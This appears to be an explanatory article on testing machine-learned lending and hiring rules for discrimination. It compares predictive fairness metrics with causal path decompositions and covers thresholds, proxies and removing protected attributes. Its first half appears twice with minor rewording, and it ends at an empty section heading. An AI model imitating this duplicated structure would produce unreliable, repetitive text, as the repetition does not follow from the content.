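# Causal effects and predictive accuracy as tests of discrimination in machine-learned decision rules

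## Two ways to ask whether a decision rule discriminates

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals base many decisions about people on statistical predictions. A computer fits a formula to records of past cases, the formula gives each new person a score (say, an estimated chance of repaying a loan), and the organisation acts on the score. A decision rule is the whole procedure that turns information about a person into a decision. Many countries legally restrict decisions based on race, sex, age and similar characteristics, known as protected attributes, so anyone who builds, buys or challenges such a rule needs a way to test it for discrimination.

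A predictive test measures how often a decision rule is right and how its predictions and errors are distributed across groups, while a causal test examines whether the protected attribute influences the decisions, and through which pathways. The two tests can give different answers for the same rule. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that maximises overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

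### The bank's table

Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications, 100 from people in group 1 and 100 from people in group 0. Its model gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.4 as an estimate of the chance of repayment. The bank lends to everyone who scores above a threshold of 0.5. A single threshold for everybody is a natural choice: Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, cite results showing that such a rule maximises the decision-maker's utility, provided that the score is close to the true probability and the utility takes a fairly simple form. The invented results are these:

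| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Group 0 | 24 | 6 | 28 | 42 |

A real bank could not fill in the last two columns because it never learns what refused applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. For now, we assume the bank knows what every applicant would do.

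Accuracy is the share of decisions in which the bank lends to someone who repays or refuses someone who would default. The bank gets 72 of 100 decisions right in group 1 and 66 of 100 in group 0, or 69% overall.

Statistical parity requires equal average scores or selection rates across groups. The bank fails it badly, with approval rates of 60% and 30%.

Calibration requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The bank's scores meet this requirement. Of the people who score 0.8, 80% repay in each group (48 of 60 and 24 of 30), and of those who score 0.4, 40% would repay in each. For yes-or-no predictions, the corresponding requirement is predictive parity, which means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups.

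Error-rate parity requires the groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Here, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. The bank lends to 12 of the 36 people in group 1 who default or would have defaulted (33%), and to 6 of the 48 in group 0 (12.5%). A false negative is the refusal of a loan to someone who would have repaid it. The bank refuses 16 of the 64 people in group 1 who repay or would have repaid (25%), and 28 of the 52 in group 0 (54%).

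A creditworthy applicant from group 0 is more than twice as likely to be refused as one from the other group, and the bank can answer that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for everyone. Both statements are correct. When groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no rule can in general satisfy both error-rate parity and predictive parity. Mitchell and colleagues connect the disagreement to a difference in viewpoint. Error-rate parity compares people with the same outcome, which is closer to how applicants see the matter. The bank doesn't yet know who will repay when it decides, so its view is closer to predictive parity, which compares people who received the same decision.

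All the figures above come from the eight counts in the table, so an auditor can calculate them without knowing what information the model used, what the applicants earned or why the groups differ. Hardt, Price and Srebro call such tests oblivious in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

### Causes and paths

To run a causal test, an auditor needs an account of how the decisions come about. Auditors usually write this account as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it may influence. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, because a missing arrow rules out an influence that an arrow would only allow for.

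In the bank's case, the graph might contain the path group → income → decision. Group membership affects what people earn, perhaps through schooling or employers' behaviour, and the model uses earnings. Income is then a mediator, a variable that the protected attribute influences and that influences the decision. If the model also uses group membership itself, the graph has an arrow group → decision. There may also be a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Suppose people born in the city more often belong to group 1, and the bank favours people born there. Group and approval are then correlated through the path group ← region → decision, even if group membership influences nothing.

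Causal questions concern interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value for everybody, which removes every arrow pointing into that variable in the causal graph, and lets the effects follow through the remaining arrows. The results can differ from a comparison of the groups as they are, as *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) shows with an invented system that fires teachers. The two groups are teachers whose pupils started the year at a low level and teachers whose pupils started at a high level. The system fires 5.8% of each group, so statistical parity holds. But schools in rich neighbourhoods have few low-level classes, and the system fires a quarter of the teachers there who have one. If every teacher had a low-level class, the system would fire 13% of them. If every teacher had a high-level class, it would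 fire about 4.4%. The observed rates are equal because the location of the school is a confounder that hides this difference.

Let X be the group, with values x0 and x1, let W be the mediators (here, income), and let Y be the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y(x1) is the decision an applicant would get after an intervention that sets X to x1. W(x0) is the income the same applicant would have if X were set to x0. Y(x1, W(x0)) is the decision the applicant would get if X were set to x1 but income were set to W(x0). E is the average over all applicants.

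Total effect = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0)]

Direct effect = E[Y(x1, W(x0))] − E[Y(x0)]

Indirect effect = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, W(x0))]

The direct effect is the change in the decision when the group changes and income stays as it was. The indirect effect is the change that passes through income. They add up to the total effect because the mixed term, which combines the group from one situation with the income from another, cancels. No real applicant has that combination, and analysts can calculate the mixed term from ordinary data only under assumptions about the causal graph. Access to the model helps a good deal with the direct effect, because an auditor can run each application twice, changing only the group entry.

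The gap that the bank's critics actually see is the difference in approval rates, E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y | X = x0]. It can differ from the total effect, because people who are in group 1 may differ from applicants in general in ways that group membership did not produce. The remainder is the spurious part:

Spurious part = (E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y(x1)]) − (E[Y | X = x0] − E[Y(x0)])

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the observed gap is the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious part. (They define the indirect effect with the opposite sign, and therefore subtract it.)

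In a numerical version of the bank example, an applicant's chance of approval starts at 12%. Being in group 1 adds 10 percentage points, having a high income adds 40, and being born in the city adds 20. Group membership influences income, so that 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have a high income. 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 were born in the city, and region does not affect income. The approval rates are therefore 60% for group 1 and 30% for group 0, as in the table. Of the 30-point gap, 10 points are the direct effect of group membership, 12 are the indirect effect through income (40 times the difference of 0.3), and 8 are the spurious part due to region (20 times the difference of 0.4).

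An analyst with a more detailed graph can calculate a path-specific effect, which is the effect along a chosen set of arrows. For example, the analyst could separate the effect of group membership on income through schooling from its effect through employers' discrimination, and object to only one of them.

These effects are averages, so they can hide opposite effects in different groups. Plečko and Bareinboim construct a hiring rule that gives young men a 20-point advantage over young women and older women a 20-point advantage over older men. With equal numbers of young and old, the average direct effect of sex is zero, although the rule uses sex in every decision. A nonzero direct effect therefore shows that the rule uses the attribute, but a zero effect is weaker evidence that it does not. Counterfactual fairness avoids averaging by requiring that each person's decision stay the same when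 the attribute is changed, but checking this requires knowing much more about each person.

### One table, two explanations

The 30-point gap could also have a much simpler origin than the mixture above. Here are two, with the causal graph for each.

In one version, the model uses only income, and the graph is group → income → decision, with another arrow from income to repayment. Sixty people in group 1 and 30 in group 0 have a high income. In both groups, high earners repay 80% of the time and low earners 40%, so the model scores them 0.8 and 0.4. The direct effect of group on the decision is zero, and the indirect effect is 30 points.

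In the other version, the model uses a credit grade and group membership. Each group has 30 applicants with the top grade, 30 with the middle grade and 40 with the bottom grade. Top-grade applicants repay 80% of the time and bottom-grade applicants 40%. Middle-grade applicants repay 80% of the time in group 1 but only 40% in group 0, perhaps because those in group 0 lose their jobs more often, which the bank does not record. A model that predicts well will therefore score the middle grade 0.8 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0. The graph has arrows from group and from grade to the decision, and from both to repayment. The indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is 30 percentage points, because the 30 middle-grade applicants in group 0 would have got loans if they had been in group 1 with the same grade.

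Both versions produce exactly the counts in the table above. They therefore have the same accuracy, approval rates, calibration and error rates, and they match on any other metric an auditor could calculate from the group, the score, the decision and repayment. Yet many people would readily call the second bank's conduct discrimination but would consider the first bank's debatable.

Hardt, Price and Srebro constructed the original example of this kind, using continuous scores. In one of their scenarios, the most accurate score adds a bonus or a penalty for group membership to a feature such as financial activity. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, and repayment depends on wealth alone. The joint distribution of group, repayment and score is the same in both.

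## Two ways to ask whether a decision rule discriminates

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals base many decisions about people on statistical predictions. A computer fits a formula to records of past cases, the formula gives each new person a score (say, an estimated chance of repaying a loan), and the organisation acts on the score. This procedure, from the information about a person to the decision, is a decision rule. Many countries legally restrict decisions based on race, sex, age and similar characteristics, known as protected attributes, so anyone who builds, buys or challenges a decision rule needs a way to test it for discrimination.

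With a predictive test, an auditor checks how often the rule is right and how its predictions and errors differ across groups. With a causal test, the auditor checks whether the protected attribute influences the decisions, and by what route. The two tests can give different answers for the same rule. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit-scoring model that maximises overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

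### The bank's table

Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications, 100 from people in group 1 and 100 from people in group 0. Its model gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.4 as an estimate of the chance of repayment. The bank lends to everyone who scores above a threshold of 0.5. A single threshold for everybody is a natural choice: Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, cite results showing that such a rule maximises the decision-maker's utility, provided that the score is close to the true probability and the utility takes a fairly simple form. The invented results are these:

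| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Group 0 | 24 | 6 | 28 | 42 |

A real bank could not fill in the last two columns because it never learns what refused applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. For now, we assume the bank knows what every applicant would do.

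Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, which means lending to people who repay and refusing people who would default. The bank gets 72 of 100 decisions right in group 1 and 66 of 100 in group 0, or 69% overall.

Statistical parity requires equal average scores or selection rates across groups. The bank fails it badly, with approval rates of 60% and 30%.

Calibration requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The bank's scores meet this requirement. Of the people who score 0.8, 80% repay in each group (48 of 60, and 24 of 30), and of those who score 0.4, 40% would repay in each. For yes-or-no predictions, the corresponding requirement is predictive parity, which requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups.

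Error-rate parity requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In this example, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. The bank lends to 12 of the 36 people in group 1 who default or would have defaulted (33%), and to 6 of the 48 in group 0 (12.5%). A false negative is a refusal to lend to someone who would have repaid. The bank refuses 16 of the 64 people in group 1 who repay or would have repaid (25%), and 28 of the 52 in group 0 (54%).

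So a creditworthy applicant from group 0 faces more than twice the risk of refusal, and the bank can answer that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for everyone. Both statements are correct, but a rule generally cannot satisfy both standards when groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect. Mitchell and colleagues connect the disagreement to different viewpoints. Error-rate parity compares people with the same outcome, which is closer to the applicant's view, while predictive parity compares people who received the same decision, which is all the bank knows when it decides.

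An auditor can calculate every figure above from the eight counts in the table, without knowing what information the model used, what the applicants earned or why the groups differ. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call tests of this kind "oblivious".

### Causes and paths

To run a causal test, the auditor needs an account of how the decisions come about. This account is usually a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it may influence. As Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out an influence that the arrow would only allow for.

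In the bank's case, the graph might contain the path group → income → decision, because group membership affects what people earn, perhaps through schooling or the behaviour of employers, and the model uses income. Income is then a mediator, a variable that the protected attribute influences and that influences the decision. If the model also uses group membership itself, the graph has an arrow group → decision. The graph may also contain a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes them correlate without either causing the other. Suppose people born in the city more often belong to group 1, and the bank favours people born in the city. Then the path group ← region → decision makes group membership correlate with approval, even if group membership influences nothing.

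Causal questions concern interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value for everybody, which removes every arrow into that variable from the causal graph, and lets the effects follow through the rest of the graph. The result can differ from a comparison of the groups as they are, as *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) shows with an invented system that fires teachers. The attribute in question is whether a teacher's pupils started the year at a low or a high level. The system fires 5.8% of teachers in both groups, so statistical parity holds. But it would fire 13% of teachers if they all had low-level classes, and about 4.4% if they all had high-level ones. The observed rates are equal because the school's location is a confounder. Schools in rich neighbourhoods have few low-level classes, but the system fires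 a quarter of the teachers there who have one.

Let X be the group, with values x0 and x1, let W be the mediators (here, income), and let Y be the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y(x1) is the decision an applicant would get if an intervention set X to x1. W(x0) is the income the same applicant would have if X were set to x0. Y(x1, W(x0)) is the decision the applicant would get if X were set to x1 but income were what it would have been under x0. E is the average over all applicants.

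Total effect = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0)]

Direct effect = E[Y(x1, W(x0))] − E[Y(x0)]

Indirect effect = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, W(x0))]

The direct effect is the change in the decision when the group changes and income stays as it was. The indirect effect is the change that passes through income. The two add up to the total effect because the mixed term, which is the decision for an applicant with the group from one situation and the income from another, cancels. No real applicant has that combination, and analysts can calculate the term from ordinary data only under assumptions about the causal graph. Access to the model makes the direct effect much easier to measure, because an auditor can run each application twice, changing only the group entry.

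The gap that the bank's critics actually see is the difference in approval rates, E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y | X = x0]. It can differ from the total effect, because people who are in group 1 may differ from applicants in general in ways that group membership did not produce. The remainder is the spurious part:

Spurious part = (E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y(x1)]) − (E[Y | X = x0] − E[Y(x0)])

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the observed gap is the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious part. (They define the indirect effect with the opposite sign, and therefore subtract it.)

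In a numerical version of the bank example, an applicant's chance of approval starts at 12%. Being in group 1 adds 10 percentage points, having a high income adds 40, and being born in the city adds 20. Group membership affects income, so 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have a high income. 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 were born in the city, and region does not affect income. The approval rates are therefore 60% for group 1 and 30% for group 0, as in the table. Of the 30-point gap, 10 points are the direct effect, 12 are the indirect effect through income (40 times the difference of 0.3), and 8 are the spurious part due to region (20 times the difference of 0.4).

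An analyst with a more detailed graph can calculate a path-specific effect, the effect along a chosen set of arrows. For example, the analyst could separate the effect of group membership on income through schooling from its effect through employers' discrimination, and object to only one of them.

These are averages, so opposite effects in different groups can cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim construct a hiring rule that gives young men a 20-point advantage over young women and older women a 20-point advantage over older men. With equal numbers of young and old, the average direct effect of sex is zero, even though the rule uses sex in every decision. A nonzero direct effect therefore shows that the rule uses the attribute, but a zero effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Counterfactual fairness avoids averaging by requiring that each person's decision stay the same if their attribute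 were different, but this requires knowing much more about each person.

### One table, two explanations

The bank's 30-point gap could also have a simpler cause than this mixture. Suppose the model uses only income, and the graph is group → income → decision, with another arrow from income to repayment. Sixty people in group 1 and 30 in group 0 have a high income. In both groups, high earners repay 80% of the time and low earners 40%, so the model scores them 0.8 and 0.4. Group then has no direct effect on the decision and an indirect effect of 30 points through income.

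Now suppose instead that the model uses a credit grade and group membership. Each group has 30 applicants with the top grade, 30 with the middle grade and 40 with the bottom grade. Top-grade applicants repay 80% of the time and bottom-grade applicants 40%. Middle-grade applicants repay 80% of the time in group 1 but only 40% in group 0, perhaps because members of group 0 lose their jobs more often, which the bank does not record. A model that predicts well will therefore give middle-grade applicants a score of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. In the causal graph, group and grade each have arrows to the decision and to repayment. The indirect effect is zero. The direct effect is 30 points, because the 30 middle-grade applicants in group 0 would have got loans if they had been in group 1 with the same grade.

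Both banks produce exactly the counts in the table above, so any metric an auditor could calculate from group, score, decision and repayment is the same for both, including accuracy, approval rates, calibration and error rates. Yet many people would call the grade-and-group rule discrimination without hesitation but find the income rule debatable.

Hardt, Price and Srebro built the original example of this kind, with continuous scores. In one of their scenarios, the most accurate score adds a bonus or penalty for group membership to a feature such as financial activity. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, and repayment depends on wealth alone. The joint distribution of group, repayment and score is the same in both scenarios, but to equalise error rates, the lender drops the group term in the first and has to start adjusting for group membership in the second.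 An auditor who demands error-rate parity based only on the joint distribution does not know which of these changes the lender will have to make.

People often interpret error-rate parity causally. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) observes that they are likely to understand it as requiring that group membership affect the prediction only as far as the true outcome justifies. Equal error rates do not show whether this requirement is met.

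Adding more columns to the table would help. If the auditor of the income-only bank added income, the table would show that people with equal incomes get equal decisions. But it would not show why income differs between the groups. Suppose region of birth influenced both group and income, and group membership had no effect on income. If nobody had recorded region, the data could look the same as if group membership affected income, but the 30-point difference would be spurious instead of indirect.

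Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that no criterion based on the joint distribution can always settle whether the most accurate predictor carries illegitimate influence from the attribute. This holds even when the table includes all the features and people agree on which of them may legitimately carry that influence. The proof uses graphs that violate faithfulness, the assumption that variables look unrelated in the data only when the graph makes them so, not because two influences cancel. Where faithfulness and some related conditions hold, data can sometimes settle the matter. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors. This seems right, because a designer who tunes a model until some dependence disappears is creating a cancellation on purpose.

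The causal auditor overcomes the limits of the table by adding assumptions, and a wrong graph will give a wrong answer. Researchers also disagree about what the interventions mean. Mitchell and colleagues contrast the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who allows statements such as "if they had been white" without any account of how that would come about, with the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, who want a well-defined intervention, such as changing the name on a résumé. The stricter view makes the question easier to test but narrower, because a name is only a proxy, meaning a variable that carries information about the attribute.

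### Which paths the law cares about

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse, because of a protected attribute, than a similarly situated person from another group would be treated. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Business necessity is the defence that the needs of the job or the business justify such a practice. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected that defence for a company whose high-school diploma requirement for better-paid jobs excluded Black workers more often than white ones.

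Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path, and disparate impact to the direct, indirect and spurious paths. Business necessity is then a list of variables whose contribution the court will excuse. If a court accepted income as necessary to lending, the bank with the mixed rule would still be accountable for the 10 points from the direct path and the 8 from region.

Researchers disagree about which of these parts count as discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues note that causal definitions of fairness generally permit the spurious part, because the attribute does not cause it, while researchers on health disparities count it. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two opposite starting points for judging indirect paths. A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless it runs through a variable that people have accepted as legitimate, whereas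 a benevolent observer objects only to paths that run through a proxy. Proxies also complicate the match between causal paths and legal categories. If a bank guesses applicants' group membership from their surnames and refuses them on that basis, the graph shows only an indirect path from group to decision, but the bank's conduct is hard to distinguish from reading the group off the application form.

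Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) raises the deeper objection that limiting discrimination to direct effects misunderstands what it is to live as a member of a race in a society organised by race. If lower pay and worse schooling are part of being a member of group 0, an analyst who holds income fixed while changing the group removes part of what they are studying.

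## Why an accurate hiring model keeps the effect of sex in past decisions

Suppose a firm wants to automate its hiring and trains a model on the decisions its managers made in the past. Women and men apply in equal numbers, and 40% of the women and 60% of the men have a certain qualification. The managers hired unqualified women with a probability of 0.2. Being a man added 0.1 to an applicant's chance, and having the qualification added 0.4. These invented numbers give the following hiring rates:

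| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Without the qualification | 20% | 30% |
| With the qualification | 60% | 70% |
| All applicants | 36% | 54% |

The managers hired 54% of the men and 36% of the women, a gap of 18 percentage points. The causal graph has an arrow from sex to the decision, a path sex → qualification → decision, and no confounders, so the gap has no spurious part. If the managers had treated the women as men, and the women had kept their own qualifications, the managers would have hired 46% of them (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%). The direct effect is therefore 10 points (46 − 36) and the indirect effect is 8 (54 − 46).

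Given enough records, a model with sex and qualification as inputs can learn the four probabilities exactly. Its scores are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and no other score based on these two inputs has a smaller average squared error. The scores are also calibrated in both groups. For instance, the managers hired 60% of the women who score 0.6. The average score is 0.36 for women and 0.54 for men, so the model reproduces the managers' 18-point gap, of which 10 points are a direct effect of sex and 8 are indirect. "Accurate" here means that the model predicts what the managers would have done, and nobody has checked whether they chose well.

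### Why accuracy reproduces causal effects

The calibration and the matching split are not specific to these numbers. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) prove in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that a score is calibrated whenever it equals the true probability of the outcome given all the inputs, including the protected attribute. For example, people in one group who score 0.6 may have very different records, but each record goes with a 60% chance of the outcome because the score equals the true probability. So 60% of these people have the outcome, and the same argument applies to any other group.

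A second theorem, in Plečko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* (2024), is about causes. Under their assumptions, such a score has the same direct, indirect and spurious parts as the outcome it predicts. Let Y be that outcome (here, the managers' decision), Z the confounders and W the mediators. Every average that the analyst needs has the form

E[Y(x, W(x′)) | X = x″] = Σ E[Y | x, z, w] × P(w | x′, z) × P(z | x″)

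where the sum runs over all values z and w. The left side is the average outcome that members of group x″ would have if their group were x and their mediators were what they would be under x′. The 46% above is an average of this kind, with x for men and x′ and x″ for women. On the right side, the outcome appears only in the term E[Y | x, z, w], and that term is the score. An analyst who replaces Y with the score therefore gets the same number. The direct, indirect and spurious parts are differences between such averages, so they match as well.

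If sex systematically influenced past hiring decisions, it helps to predict them, and a model that left out this influence would predict less accurately. For a score that falls short of the ideal, *Mind the Gap* adds a correction to each path, equal to the difference between the attribute's effect on the actual score and its effect on the ideal one.

The theorem assumes that the attribute does not influence the confounders and that the data include every confounder. Suppose family contacts help people both to get the qualification and to get hired, but the firm doesn't record them. If women find the qualification harder to get, the women who have it may be unusually well connected, so comparing them with qualified men would not isolate the effect of sex. The score would still be accurate and calibrated, but the direct effect of sex on the score would differ from its direct effect on the managers'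 decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that analysts in this position calculate a range for each effect instead of a single number, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does.

"Direct" also means only that an effect passes through no recorded mediator. If the managers had never considered sex but had favoured people with experience of night shifts, which more men had and which the firm did not record, the records could look just like those in the table. An accurate model would then use sex as a stand-in for the unrecorded experience, so the firm would start treating women differently from men with the same experience, which its managers never did.

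### What a threshold does to the gap

If the firm hires everyone who scores above a threshold, the choice of threshold makes a large difference:

| Threshold | Women hired | Men hired | Gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 100% | 60 points | 60 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0 | 20 | 71% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 60% | 60 points | 40 | 20 | 67% |

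At the most accurate threshold, 0.5, the rule hires everyone with the qualification and nobody without it. Its decisions match the managers' for 72% of women and 70% of men. Changing the sex on an application never changes the decision, so the direct effect is zero, even though the model uses sex to calculate every score. The indirect effect, however, grows from 8 points to 20. The scores were calibrated, but the decisions fail predictive parity because the threshold treats scores of 0.6 and 0.7 the same. The managers would have hired 60% of the women the rule selects and 70% of the men.

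At a threshold of 0.25, every man gets the job, because even unqualified men score 0.3, while women still need the qualification. Changing the women's sex but keeping their qualifications would raise their hiring rate from 40% to 100%. That accounts for the whole 60-point gap, so the indirect effect is zero. This split depends on changing the attribute first, as the definitions in *Mind the Gap* do. If an analyst first gave the women the men's qualifications, their rate would rise from 40% to 60%, and then to 100% after changing their sex, which makes 20 points indirect and 40 direct. The order does not matter for the scores themselves, because the effects of sex and qualification add up. A threshold makes them interact, so whether a gap counts as "all direct" is partly a matter of convention, but the size of the gap does not depend on the order.

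Plečko and Bareinboim measure the threshold's contribution with what they call the margin complement, the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. In their simplest example, managers hired 49% of women and 51% of men, and a company's model uses only sex as input. It scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the company hires no women and all the men. The margin complement is −0.49 for each woman and 0.49 for each man, so 2 percentage points of the 100-point gap come from the past decisions and 98 from the threshold.

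The gap in decisions always equals the gap in scores plus the gap in margin complements, both overall and for each path separately. In the hiring case, a threshold of 0.5 reduces the direct effect by 10 points and increases the indirect effect by 12. A threshold of 0.25 increases the direct effect by 50 points and reduces the indirect effect by 8. Thresholds can therefore shrink or enlarge inherited effects.

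Plečko and Bareinboim also apply the method to real data. In 2018 US census data on government employees, being a man had a direct positive effect on earning more than $50,000 a year. A hypothetical rule that gives a starting bonus to everyone with a predicted chance above 50% enlarged that effect. They also studied intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with a rule that keeps the half of patients at highest predicted risk in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to stay there, while the indirect and spurious parts made them more likely to. The threshold enlarged all three. (They also decompose a criminal risk score, COMPAS.)

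A firm can move its threshold without retraining the model, so an audit at one threshold may soon be out of date. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) therefore calculates the causal gap between women and men at every threshold from 0 to 1.

A firm could also set separate thresholds for women and men, as Hardt, Price and Srebro do to equalise error rates. *Mind the Gap* shows that this changes only the direct effect, because sex now enters the decision a second time. For example, the firm could keep the threshold of 0.5 but also hire a third of the unqualified women, chosen by lottery. It would then hire 60% of each sex. The indirect effect would still be 20 points in favour of men, but a direct effect of 20 points in favour of women would cancel it.

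### Deleting sex from the inputs

The obvious remedy is to delete sex from the data and retrain the model. The new model's only input is the qualification, so its score is the average hiring rate at each level. Unqualified applicants are 60% women and 40% men, so their score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. Qualified applicants are 40% women and 60% men, so their score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66. The average score is now 0.408 for women and 0.492 for men, a gap of 8.4 percentage points.

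Deleting sex from the model improves it by removing the direct effect, and at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.65 this would cut the gap in decisions from 60 points to 20. At 0.5 it changes nothing, because both models select all the qualified applicants and no one else. The remaining gap in scores is slightly more than the 8 points that the qualification produced in the managers' decisions, because the qualification now adds 0.42 to an applicant's score instead of 0.40. Qualified applicants are more often men, and the managers favoured men, so without sex in the model, the weight on the qualification includes part of that favour.

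The extra weight equals the direct effect of sex multiplied by the difference in the share of men between qualified and unqualified applicants: 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. It is small because the qualification only weakly predicts sex. If 90% of men and 10% of women had the qualification, its weight would rise to 0.48 and the gap in scores would be 38.4 points, of which the qualification alone accounts for 32. The other 6.4 points would restore more than half of the deleted 10-point direct effect.

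Economists call this omitted variable bias. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) define the resulting change in the influence of other features as induced discrimination. In their example, loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip codes. Race is correlated with zip code but not with salary. A model trained on the clerks' decisions without race gives zip code a weight proportional to its correlation with race, which turns the clerks' direct discrimination into redlining.

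Real applications contain many such clues. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions names on résumés, and also browsing histories, whose features reveal sex only in combination. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) points out that employment gaps may indicate parental leave even after software removes gendered language from a CV. With enough variables, a model may reconstruct a protected attribute such as race quite accurately.

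Deleting sex from the model also makes it worse by one predictive standard, calibration within each sex. Qualified women and qualified men now both score 0.66, but the managers hired 60% of those women and 70% of those men. An auditor who insisted on this calibration would push the firm to put sex back in.

### How much of the qualification's weight is a proxy for sex?

Sex influences who has the qualification, and the model uses the qualification, so someone could call the entire 0.42 proxy discrimination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that researchers define the term differently. Some require only that a variable be correlated with the protected attribute. Others also require that the model use the variable, or that it use the variable because of the correlation. The first two definitions would cover the qualification in any model that uses it. Under the strictest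 definition, only the extra 0.02 counts, because the managers valued the qualification at 0.40 regardless of sex.

One test that Tschantz describes would detect this 0.02. The auditor trains the model with and without the protected attribute and compares the suspected proxy's weight in the two versions. The test can fail when two predictive variables carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, may give each variable a weight of 0.5 when the model includes both, and a weight of 1 when it includes only that variable. Each would then look like a proxy for the other, and the auditor would need outside knowledge to decide which one was the proxy.

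Ferrara proposes a different test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, in which a second model predicts the protected attribute from explanations of the first model's decisions. Accuracy above chance counts as proof of unequal treatment. In the hiring case, the explanation would be how much the qualification contributed to each score. The inspector could predict "man" for every qualified applicant and "woman" for everyone else, and it would be right 60% of the time. But it would be just as accurate if the qualification had a weight of exactly 0.40. The test can therefore show that the model uses something correlated with sex, but not that the model uses it as a substitute for sex.

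To remove the extra weight, Grabowicz and colleagues train the model with the protected attribute and then average its predictions over the attribute's values. The firm would score each applicant once as a woman and once as a man and take the mean, weighted by the share of each sex among all applicants. An unqualified applicant gets (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25 and a qualified one gets (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.65. The qualification again adds 0.40 to the score, and the gap in scores is 8 points.

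They compared this method with others on artificial data. In one set-up, the outcome depended on two ordinary features and the protected attribute. As they increased the correlation between the first feature and the attribute, deleting the attribute gave that feature increasing influence, while averaging kept its influence steady and produced smaller gaps between the groups. In the other set-up, the outcome depended only on the second feature, which was correlated with the attribute, so there was no direct discrimination to remove. Models trained to enforce statistical parity or error-rate parity then began to use the first feature, even though it had no effect on the outcome.

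Even a firm that wants to ignore sex must collect data on it to do the averaging. The finished model does not need the applicant's sex, because the mean is the same for women and men with equal qualifications. The method in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) similarly uses demographic data offline, to test for proxies and train an adjustment, but never passes that data to the model that makes the predictions.

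Deleting features works better when people object to one known proxy and not to every influence of the attribute. For example, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* shows that if people object to the use of names, the firm can leave out the name and any feature that sex influences through the name, then train on the rest without further constraints. The model can still use any influence of sex that reaches the remaining features by other routes.

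### When the inherited effect may be acceptable

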